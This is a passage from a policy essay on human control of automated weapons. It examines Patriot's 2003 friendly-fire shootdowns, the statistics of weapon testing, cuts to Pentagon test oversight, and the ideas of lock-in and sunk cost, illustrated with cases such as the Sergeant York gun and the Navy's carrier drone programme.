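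Accounts differ on how long the soldiers had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, and found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains the gap. The soldiers lacked information, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If the British figure is right, these problems mattered more than the shortage of time. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, not the computer. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved this aircraft if the person approved whatever the screen showed.

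The F/A-18 was lost eleven days later, partly because of an attempt to restore human control. Hawley describes the sequence:

1. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They kept their batteries in automatic mode but had them put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could decide to engage but no missile could leave.
2. On 2 April, interference between radar signals produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
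3. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the launchers prepared in case they had to fire.
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and standby had been the only thing holding their fire. The first launcher to become ready therefore fired.
5. The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. When it switched on its own seeker to find the target, the seeker found the F/A-18.

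In Central Command's slightly different summary, two batteries mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes its statement that each report made everyone "increasingly confident" in the others. According to the passage in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre ordered the battery to "launch status", two missiles then launched, and soldiers had broken the procedure for reaching that status. This fits the steps Hawley described, but the summary also describes the staff as having to launch quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire. The Post reported that they had ordered the launch.

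If Hawley is right, nobody at the command centre decided to shoot, because the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what the order would do. If the staff did mean to fire, they relied on reports that seemed independent but shared the same error. They lacked effective control either way, but a clearer switch would have helped only in the first case. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

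### What investigators blamed

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where the shootings were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of them. He described the crews' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the official inquiries' files, interviewing knowledgeable people around the base, and watching crews train and operate, and briefed Vane that October. With this method, the team could identify plausible causes but not measure how much each contributed, and Vane's question was already based on the assumption that the shootings had been hard to avoid.

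The team's first finding was "undisciplined automation" during development. Designers had automated functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and left operators the tasks the machine could not handle. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Nobody tested the assumption that crews would catch the software's classification errors.

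The second finding was misuse by the crews in the form of automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to stop checking it and accept what it recommends. The team did not put most of the blame on the soldiers, who had done what the Army trained them to do. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces these failings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

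In a separate investigation, a Defense Science Board task force (2005) came to a similar view of the automation. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but not to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

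This ratio helps explain how a generally accurate system could fire so many of its shots at friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. A system with that error rate that never missed an enemy missile would still have fired on two friendly aircraft for every nine missiles. The same error rate would hardly matter in a nuclear salvo, with hundreds of warheads and few friendly aircraft at the edge of space, so logic that was accurate enough for Safeguard could be too inaccurate for Patriot.

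Automation was one of several problems. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Batteries were also badly connected to the rest of the air defence network. The British inquiry concluded that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. But transponders sometimes fail, and a crew with effective control might still have caught the error.

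The automation also had benefits. The Defense Science Board called the missile defence a substantial success, with eight clear intercepts and a probable ninth, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The Army might have avoided the two shootings by banning automatic mode outright, but some of those missiles might then have got through.

### What the Army changed and what it left alone

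The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, first responded to the shootdown of the F/A-18 by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries then needed specific permission for each engagement, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Hawley writes that this took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Such restrictions gave people real control over each shot but removed much of the protection that Patriot was there to provide.

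A later, more precise modification called Weapon Safe requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a target. It does not put the launchers on standby, so crews can prepare to fire without firing. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* describes how the Army also added satellite radio links at battalion level and improved the software that identifies aircraft. The Army tried out a larger command team as well, to take over decisions from the two people in the control van.

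Training changed less. Crews began to practise situations like those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classifications, but their courses did not become much longer. Hawley's team demonstrated a programme of repeated, coached practice intended to build expertise. Units could then obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its training around the method. It also kept moving people to new jobs before they were truly proficient.

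The results showed up in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, in which Hawley found that friendly-fire errors like those of the war were still too frequent. The soldiers in the test had not been properly trained, so it is hard to tell how much the software was to blame. But the request to release the software to units mostly left out these human problems. Some years later the Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests. The weakness extends beyond Patriot. Investigators again cited a lack of training when a Navy cruiser shot down another F/A-18 in December 2024, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

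Hawley's 2007 review suggests why the equipment changed more than the training. If a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it before the Army will release the system, and an independent evaluator checks progress. If a test reveals poor training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but cannot make them respond.

### Inherited automation

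Hawley blames the problems partly on the traditional stage-by-stage way of buying weapons, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall". Most serious evaluation happens just before a milestone review, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to rethink it. He argues that developers can therefore be stuck with a flawed initial concept.

Patriot's history supports the part of this argument about early choices. Its developers adopted Safeguard's logic without examining how the two missions differed, which left later crews to either approve every shot or supervise a system they could barely control. But the public record does not show that a requirement forced the developers to adopt that logic. The automatic mode existed before the mission that made it necessary, and it became normal because it seemed to succeed in 1991.

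The Army had studies that advised against automatic mode before it fielded Patriot, and at first it followed them. It then had years of exercises and tests in which to reconsider. Weapon Safe later returned the decision to fire to the crew without requiring a new weapon, so human consent had been possible with the existing design. Between 1991 and 2003, confidence in the system seems to have been a bigger obstacle to human control than engineering was.

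A general rule requiring human control did not help either. For about 20 years, Hawley writes, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a mandate similar to the current directive's call for human judgment. Nobody clearly defined the phrase, and officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement.

It is unclear how often other weapons acquire their automation this way. Hawley has seen the same one-way development process in the programmes to replace Patriot, but he does not report whether their engagement logic also came from an older system.

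## What safety evidence can exist at each stage

The studies that advised against Patriot's automatic mode came before the system entered service, but about ten years after the Army awarded the development contract. That fits the second premise, that safety evidence comes only after the requirement, although some kinds of evidence can come much earlier.

### Before there is a weapon to test

When an air force first considers buying an anti-drone gun, its best evidence is the record of whatever guards its bases now, such as engagement logs, exercise reports and near misses. These show the mistakes crews make in actual service. Their value depends on how closely the old job resembles the new one. Suppose an older automatic gun guarded a desert airstrip for five years, with four friendly flights a day, and never fired at any of those 7,300 flights. That record is weak evidence that a new gun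 would be safe at a busy base where helicopters come and go at low level, because hardly any of the earlier flights resembled the ones the new gun must not fire at.

Once officials have drafted a requirement, analysts can look for hazards on paper. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a method called system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they then ask whether it would be dangerous to give it at the wrong moment, give it too late, or fail to give it. For the gun, they would ask what happens if the sergeant takes it off standby while it is still in automatic mode. Asking the same question about Patriot's launchers before the war might have exposed the sequence that, in Hawley's account, destroyed the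 F/A-18. But the method cannot establish how often a crew would make the mistake, and it depends on analysts thinking of the right questions.

It also helps to write down what the weapon must not do. Without a written prohibition on firing at helicopters, the air force might never plan a test for it. Tate and Sparrow pointed out in 2018 that programmes rarely treat prohibitions as requirements. Officials certify that a rifle will not explode in a soldier's face, but not that it will never shoot a civilian, because armies rely on selecting and training soldiers to prevent that. When a weapon chooses its own targets, its designers have to take over part of that job. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Fasano and Silva (2026), found that the department still had no structured way to write, manage and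 test such prohibitions. It proposes separate software that would enforce fixed limits however the mission software changed.

### Simulators and stand-ins

An air force can test the human part of the system before it has a gun. It could seat twenty crews at a mock console and show them an incoming raid that includes a friendly helicopter mislabelled as a drone. If ten crews approve the shot, the true error rate in that situation is probably between a quarter and three-quarters. Even the low end of that range would show that human approval offers little protection with that display. Cummings and Mitchell ran this kind of experiment with four simulated drones.

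Experiments with volunteers are cheap because a few trials can reveal a common failure, but they reproduce the conditions of service less well. A volunteer who knows that something will happen within the hour is more alert than a soldier on the tenth quiet night of a deployment, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

Developers can also run the new software on an existing vehicle, or in a simulation that runs thousands of raids overnight. The quality of the simulated enemy limits what they can learn. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) admits that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the department can develop validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. The office also wants investment in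 a credible simulated test range for autonomous systems.

### Fifty trials without a failure

Suppose the firm now has a working gun, and testers fly a friendly helicopter past it 50 times without the gun firing. If each pass is independent and carries the same probability *p* of a mistaken shot, the chance of *n* clean passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

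(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 50 trials, the bound is 5.8%. A gun that fired at 5.8% of friendly helicopters would have a one-in-twenty chance of letting 50 pass without firing. At a base with 100 friendly flights a day, it would fire on nearly six.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the gun fails once. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the gun would fire at a friendly aircraft every ten days at this base. In 2003, Patriot shot down friendly aircraft at a rate of about one per 20,000 sorties. Ruling out a rate that high would take some 60,000 trials without a failure, more than the number of sorties the coalition flew in that war.

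Testers can do better by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose the gun might fire only at helicopters whose transponders have failed, and transponders fail on one flight in 1,000. If the gun passes 29 trials with the transponder off, testers can put its failure rate in that condition below 1 in 10, and therefore below 1 in 10,000 over all flights. This works only if they know which conditions are dangerous and how common they are.

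### When clean trials mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the weapon will meet in service. Fifty passes by the same helicopter on a clear morning are evidence mainly about that helicopter on clear mornings. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists other factors that could matter, including sun angle, snow, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders, friendly vehicles and the enemy's actions, and estimates that their possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

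The trials must also be independent. Ten guns tested five times each provide 50 results, but these may not be independent, because all ten guns run the same software. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, has warned that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. A blind spot in the software would be present at every base with the gun, whereas a sergeant who misreads a symbol endangers only one base.

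An enemy can make old test results obsolete by changing tactics. If attackers learn that the gun spares anything that moves like a helicopter, they can program their drones to fly that way. The air force then has to narrow the exemption, which puts real helicopters at greater risk than in the trials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first head of AI, said that competition with China could lead the department to skimp on testing, and that "the adversary always gets a vote", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

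A force may also change how it uses a weapon. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. People adapted in that case, but with an autonomous weapon, testers would have to establish whether the software could cope with the new task.

Finally, a software update can change the failure rate that the trials measured. Testers can repeat a selection of earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse, but the 2,995 clean passes were made with the old version. Systems that keep learning in service are not yet widespread, but every test result for one would be "only a snapshot", in the guidebook's words. The guidebook describes an imaginary vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change is so slight that users might not notice it until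 they needed the vehicle to cross brown ground.

### Why learned software is harder to verify

Tate and Sparrow use car tyres to explain why testing a sample of conditions often fails for autonomous systems. Tyre testers can try a few combinations of road, temperature and rain and infer the rest, because they know from physics which conditions matter and that grip changes smoothly between most of them. With an autonomous system, testers may not know which inputs the software is sensitive to, there may be too many of them, and performance may change abruptly between two conditions that look alike to a person. For example, the gun might spare a helicopter at 200 m and at 300 m but fire on it at 250 m with the sun behind it.

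Engineers check conventional safety software partly by measuring how much of the program their tests have run, including the alternative paths at each branch. According to slides from a workshop at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, such coverage measures do not work for neural networks, the usual form of learned software. A neural network puts almost every input through the same arithmetic, so a test can run all the code while leaving most of the network's possible behaviour unexplored. Engineers can also verify conventional software by mathematical proof, but Goussac and Boulanin report that this remains difficult for machine learning. Developers therefore rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which give only partial evidence.

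Finding a failure does not necessarily reveal its cause. Tate and Sparrow imagine a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a threat. The sensors may have missed the threat, or the software may have misidentified it, judged it unimportant or chosen not to report it. If the software misidentified the threat, the fault could lie in the algorithm, the training data or an ordinary bug. To tell these causes apart, testers would need instruments that record what happens inside the software, and the firm may resist this to protect its trade secrets.

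Nobody can prove that a complex system will never do something, so Tate and Sparrow recommend judging it by how hard people have tried to make it fail. The usual practice, they say, is to do only enough testing to show that a weapon has met its threshold. They would also keep the whole history of a system's tests, so that evaluators could see which faults developers had removed and whether new ones kept appearing. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing has moved in this direction. It now accepts that comprehensive testing is unrealistic for systems that use AI, and wants evidence gathered at the points in development where it is most informative.

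This approach also delays some of the evidence. In the traditional sequence, most experiments are finished by Milestone B, when the department commits to formal development. Tate and Sparrow expect experiments on autonomous weapons to continue well past that point, because developers cannot predict a system's behaviour from its design. The department would therefore make its main commitment while basic questions about the weapon's behaviour were still open.

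### From production to service

Before full production, ordinary soldiers test the weapon in realistic missions. These operational tests are the first chance to see the gun, its crew and the base's air traffic together, but they are small. Testers usually try a new fighter aircraft in a few standard match-ups, such as two aircraft against four, and assume that developmental tests have already covered the range of conditions. For an autonomous weapon, Tate and Sparrow found no accepted way to decide how many missions would be enough.

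Testers also want to test the weapon as the factory will deliver it. For a conventional gun, that means testing one made with the same tools and parts as the production guns. If the gun uses learned software, the training data have to match as well, because the same program trained on different data may behave differently.

In service, the gun encounters thousands of real aircraft, more than any test could include. By then, the evidence may come from accidents. It may also be incomplete, since a crew that stops a bad shot in time may not report it, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it recorded but did not transmit.

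### Who does the testing

The US military services run most operational tests. DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the important ones, judges whether they were adequate and reports to Congress. One of the scandals behind its creation was the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's failure in tests.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and end its contractor support. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which hindered the rapid fielding of weapons. It puts the savings at more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans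 to oversee testing of Golden Dome had at least partly triggered the cuts.

Before the order, the office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation, adds up to only 89. In June 2025, 30 remained, and by January 2026 the number had risen to 45. Over those months, space and strategic warfare went from three posts to nine, but land warfare, which had 19 before the cuts, went only from four to five.

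GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some of the programmes removed had been cancelled or merged.

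The office oversees few of the programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the traditional steps to field weapons faster. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them. Staff worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid some tests.

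These cuts make it less likely that someone outside the service will notice that all 50 of a gun's trials took place on clear mornings, though they do not by themselves reduce the number of trials. Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office had taken its annual reports off its website by the end of July 2026, and that two Democratic members of Congress demanded their return. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the members note that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

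The division that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from another GAO audit that the division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete two months later. The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

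Two months before the cuts at DOT&E, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published proposals for getting better evidence sooner. *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends having operators work with developers early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix, and giving testers and contractors the same validated simulation tools. It also recommends that contracts require firms to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook any. It suggests adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures put fewer lives at risk. That could make trials quicker and cheaper, which matters when a useful result takes thousands of them.

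Much of this depends on having testers available at the start, but in December 2025 GAO found that the department's test policies largely did not require their early involvement. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

### What officials could already know

Much of the evidence about how people supervise machines is older than the weapons now in development. Tate and Sparrow recall that engineers found it fairly easy to build an autopilot that held an aircraft's course and height, but much harder to get pilots and autopilots to work together without occasional crashes. Hawley's 1992 warning drew on existing research, and Cummings and Mitchell published their results in 2008. An official who now requires one operator to manage twenty attack drones can therefore know, before any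 prototype flies, that the operator is likely to miss things.

This is the best reply to the second premise, and it refutes the broad version, because officials know the general hazard in advance. They cannot know in advance how often a particular weapon, with its own display, software and crew training, will fire at something it should not. The premise holds for that figure, and officials may have to wait longer for it with learned software than they did with older equipment.

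A programme manager can easily set aside general evidence by replying that the new display solves the old problem, and only a test with that display can settle the matter. How early a test can happen depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the programme must show, before it fixes the number of operators, that they can do their job, the existing research is reason enough to demand an experiment with a mock console. Critics who must instead show that this particular weapon is dangerous usually have to wait for a prototype.

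## Lock-in and sunk cost: when a requirement becomes hard to change

Suppose trials show that the anti-drone gun's automatic mode fires on one friendly helicopter in 200, and the air force fields the gun with that mode anyway. The third premise may explain this, if the evidence came too late to change the decision, but the air force could also have kept the mode for several other reasons.

The engineers may be working on a repair that takes two years. The evidence has then changed the decision, although the delay can kill people if the gun is in service meanwhile. The generals may have read the results and decided that stopping drones quickly matters more to them, a preference their successors could easily reverse. Or the attacking drones may be killing so many people that the automatic mode saves more lives than it endangers. The evidence as a whole then supports the mode, and keeping it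 is a justified commitment.

The air force is locked in only if it would now choose differently but can't. Perhaps it bought consoles that cannot show targets one by one and cut each crew to a single sergeant, and now cannot afford to refit the guns and hire more people. Or perhaps the office that knows about the helicopters has no authority over the software.

Outsiders usually see only that the mode stayed, so to judge whether there was lock-in, they have to ask whether an affordable alternative existed and whether anybody had the power to order it. Patriot's equipment had not locked the Army in, as the Weapon Safe modification later showed, but its training came closer to lock-in because the evaluators who found it poor had no power over the commands responsible.

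### The dilemma of control

The second and third premises together restate an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

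Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing the car meant changing them too. He called this entrenchment. Weapons become entrenched in a similar way, as an air force plans its training courses, crew sizes and base layouts around the gun it has.

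Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little lasting damage. The air force could follow this advice by giving every console a consent switch and a display of individual targets, even if it expected to use the automatic mode. Genus and Stirling list other remedies from his work that later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

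Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that this advice requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If the air force could not predict what might go wrong, it could not tell whether the switch was worth its price or whether it should have spent the money on a different safeguard.

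Croy argues that people can foresee some of a technology's consequences before it is too late to act on them. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people had decades of experience with something similar. Officials now have relevant experience with weapons that select targets. They can't predict how often a new gun will fire on helicopters, but after Patriot they have good reason to expect that a supervisor will miss some of the gun's mistakes, which is enough to justify paying for a consent switch.

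### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a choice can become fixed even when everyone involved acts sensibly. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also gets better as more people adopt it, because makers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns. A user who naturally prefers B will choose A instead once

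lead of A over B > initial preference for B / benefit added by each earlier adopter

If a user values B at 10 points more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds half a point to its value, the user switches to A when A is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on, users who prefer A and users who prefer B both choose A, and its lead keeps growing. Until that happens, the lead rises and falls as if by coin toss, but Arthur proved that one technology eventually gets far enough ahead to attract both kinds of user. The winner depends on the order in which users happen to arrive, so it may be the technology that would have been worse in the long run.

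Arthur considers an outcome still flexible if a small change in the payoffs could alter someone's later choice. When A is 21 adopters ahead, a subsidy of one point would win back users who prefer B. When A is 120 ahead, the subsidy would have to be more than 50 points. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the work, adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

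The original choice may have been sensible at the time. Arthur thought that the most common case in practice was a technology that suited the conditions when people adopted it and stayed in use after those conditions changed, like the narrow gauge of British railways. Patriot's automatic mode, inherited from Safeguard, has a similar history.

Arthur's model applies only partly to weapons, because his users choose independently and none can make the others switch, whereas a defence ministry is a single buyer that can order a whole force to change equipment. His reason for increasing returns still applies. Once an air force has trained crews, built simulators and stocked spare parts for one kind of gun, another gun of that kind is cheaper to introduce than a different one. The benefits of an alternative that gave people more control would have to at least make up for the extra cost.

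### How much of the cost is committed early

Engineers often illustrate a financial counterpart of Hawley's "irreversible waterfall" with a curve that appears in many textbooks and training courses. It shows that early decisions commit most of a system's life-cycle cost long before anyone spends the money. In the version in the *Systems Engineering Handbook* of the International Council on Systems Engineering, a project has spent 8% of its life-cycle cost by the end of the concept stage but has already committed 70%. By the end of design it has spent 15% and committed 85%. The handbook credits the figures, from 1993, to the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff.

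The spending line is much better founded than the commitment line. Accountants can add up what a project has spent, but to measure what it has committed they would need to know how much later decisions could still have changed the total cost. GAO has long put operation and support at about 70% of a weapon's life-cycle cost. These costs come very late, and a force can reduce them by flying an aircraft less or retiring it early.

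Direct evidence also shows that later decisions matter. In *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008), Joseph Bolten and colleagues at the RAND Corporation examined 35 completed or nearly completed US programmes to find out why their costs had risen since formal development began. Decisions made after that point, such as buying a different quantity or changing the requirement, accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth, and mistakes in the original estimates for much less. If officials could still change the total cost that much, early decisions had not strictly fixed it.

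Early choices do constrain later ones, since an air force that orders a heavy gun will pay to transport it for decades. But the 70% figure is better read as a teaching device than as a measurement. It also refers only to money, and a consent switch might add almost nothing to a gun's cost and still change who decides to fire. A programme could therefore have committed most of its budget while the degree of autonomy was still easy to change.

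### When past spending should count

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The usual advice to ignore sunk costs is right but easily misunderstood.

Suppose the air force expected its gun to cost $200 million in total and to be worth $250 million. It has spent $160 million when a trial shows that the gun is far less useful than expected. Finishing it will cost another $40 million.

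If the finished gun would be worth only $30 million, the air force should stop, because finishing would lose a further $10 million. An official who continues so as not to "waste" the $160 million already spent commits the sunk-cost fallacy. But if the finished gun would be worth $60 million, the air force should carry on, unless some other use of the $40 million would gain more than $20 million. Nobody would have started a $200 million project to get a $60 million gun, but the past spending has made it rational to continue by reducing the remaining cost to $40 million.

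A safety flaw discovered late in a project therefore has to be much more serious than one discovered early to justify stopping it. Before the project begins, a flaw that took more than $50 million off the gun's value would be reason enough to abandon it. With only $40 million left to pay, the flaw would have to take off more than $210 million. A trial that revealed a $100 million flaw would stop the project at the beginning but not near the end, and both decisions would be reasonable.

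An air force could also repair the gun instead of cancelling it. If a $30 million repair would remove the $100 million flaw, it is worth making at either point. An air force might also refuse to put a price on its own aircrew and decide that some error rates are unacceptable whatever the gun has cost. By this arithmetic, lock-in is most likely when a weapon is nearly finished, its flaw is expensive to repair, and officials treat the harm as one cost among others.

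### How people treat sunk costs

People also continue projects when the remaining cost outweighs the benefit. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported the classic experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one, students imagined running an aviation company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on an aircraft that radar could not detect. A competitor then began selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last $1 million on finishing their own. In another group, which considered the same $1 million and the same competitor but was told the company had not yet spent anything on the aircraft, only 10 of 60 chose to go ahead.

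After posing a hypothetical question, Arkes and Blumer also tested the sunk cost effect with real money. They randomly assigned people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full $15 or a reduced price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets each and the others about 3.3. The groups did not differ reliably in the second half of the season, which suggests that the effect of a past payment fades.

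Later work supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a related experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined having a ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day. Those who imagined paying for the ticket were more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is a modest difference, and many people in the two groups would give the same answer.

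These experiments studied students and theatregoers, whose situation differs greatly from a defence official's. An official has more expert advice and often inherits a programme that someone else started, which ought to make it easier to abandon. But an official may also face pressure to continue from contractors, members of Congress with factories in their districts, and colleagues whose careers depend on the weapon. Public announcements can add to this pressure by putting a senior person's reputation at risk. The experiments make it plausible that sunk costs distort decisions about weapons, but they cannot show how often that happens.

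### Programmes that ended anyway

Defence ministries cancel some weapons even after spending a great deal on them. *Army Strong: Equipped, Trained and Ready* (2011), a review led by Gilbert Decker and Louis Wagner for the Secretary of the Army, found that since 1996 the Army had spent more than $1 billion every year on programmes it later cancelled. From 2004 it spent between $3.3 billion and $3.8 billion a year on such programmes, more than a third of its budget for developing and testing equipment.

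The largest of these was Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles, some of them uncrewed, on which the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009. He argued that their designers had relied on better information to make up for thinner armour, which did not reflect what soldiers had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2024 the Army cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion, saying that the war in Ukraine had changed aerial reconnaissance.

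The Sergeant York is an even closer comparison, since it was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that had already entered production. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, after about $1.8 billion had been spent, because operational tests had shown too little improvement to justify the cost of continuing. The cancellation contradicts the third premise, because it was based on evidence that arrived late in the programme.

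These cases show that officials can cancel a weapon even after spending heavily on it. They are weaker evidence that the system works well. High spending on cancelled programmes could mean that officials are willing to cancel, or that they usually wait too long to do so. The evidence in all three cases was also mainly about whether the weapon would be useful in battle. A gun that shoots down every drone but occasionally hits a friendly helicopter would be harder to cancel than one that misses its targets.

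### The Navy's carrier drone

The US Navy spent years and well over a billion dollars trying to put a combat drone on aircraft carriers, then bought something else. This is difficult to reconcile with the third premise. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) traces how the program's aims changed.

| Year | Programme | Main roles sought | Airspace |
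|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | N-UCAV | Reconnaissance ahead of crewed attack aircraft | Protected by enemy defences |
| 2003 | J-UCAS, joint with the Air Force | Reconnaissance, strike, electronic attack, suppression of air defences | Deep inside enemy territory |
| 2006 | N-UCAS | Reconnaissance, strike, suppression of air defences | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | UCLASS, original requirement | Surveillance and precision strike | Highly contested |
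| 2013 | UCLASS, revised requirement | Surveillance, counter-terrorism, light strike | Uncontested or lightly contested |

The Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) programme was meant to turn the lessons of an earlier demonstration into an aircraft for service. Northrop Grumman built two tailless jets, called X-47Bs, for that demonstration, which cost more than $1.4 billion. Aerospace America's *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling drone ...* (2016) reports that an X-47B made seven autonomous carrier landings in 2013, each within a few centimetres of the intended spot. In 2015, an X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel autonomously in the air.

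By then the Navy no longer wanted the kind of aircraft these tests were leading to. In December 2012, seven months before the first landing, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council had rewritten the UCLASS requirement to make surveillance in permitted airspace the main mission and affordability the top priority. A later key performance parameter set a limit of $150 million on the cost of buying enough aircraft to maintain one surveillance orbit around the clock, 600 nautical miles out.

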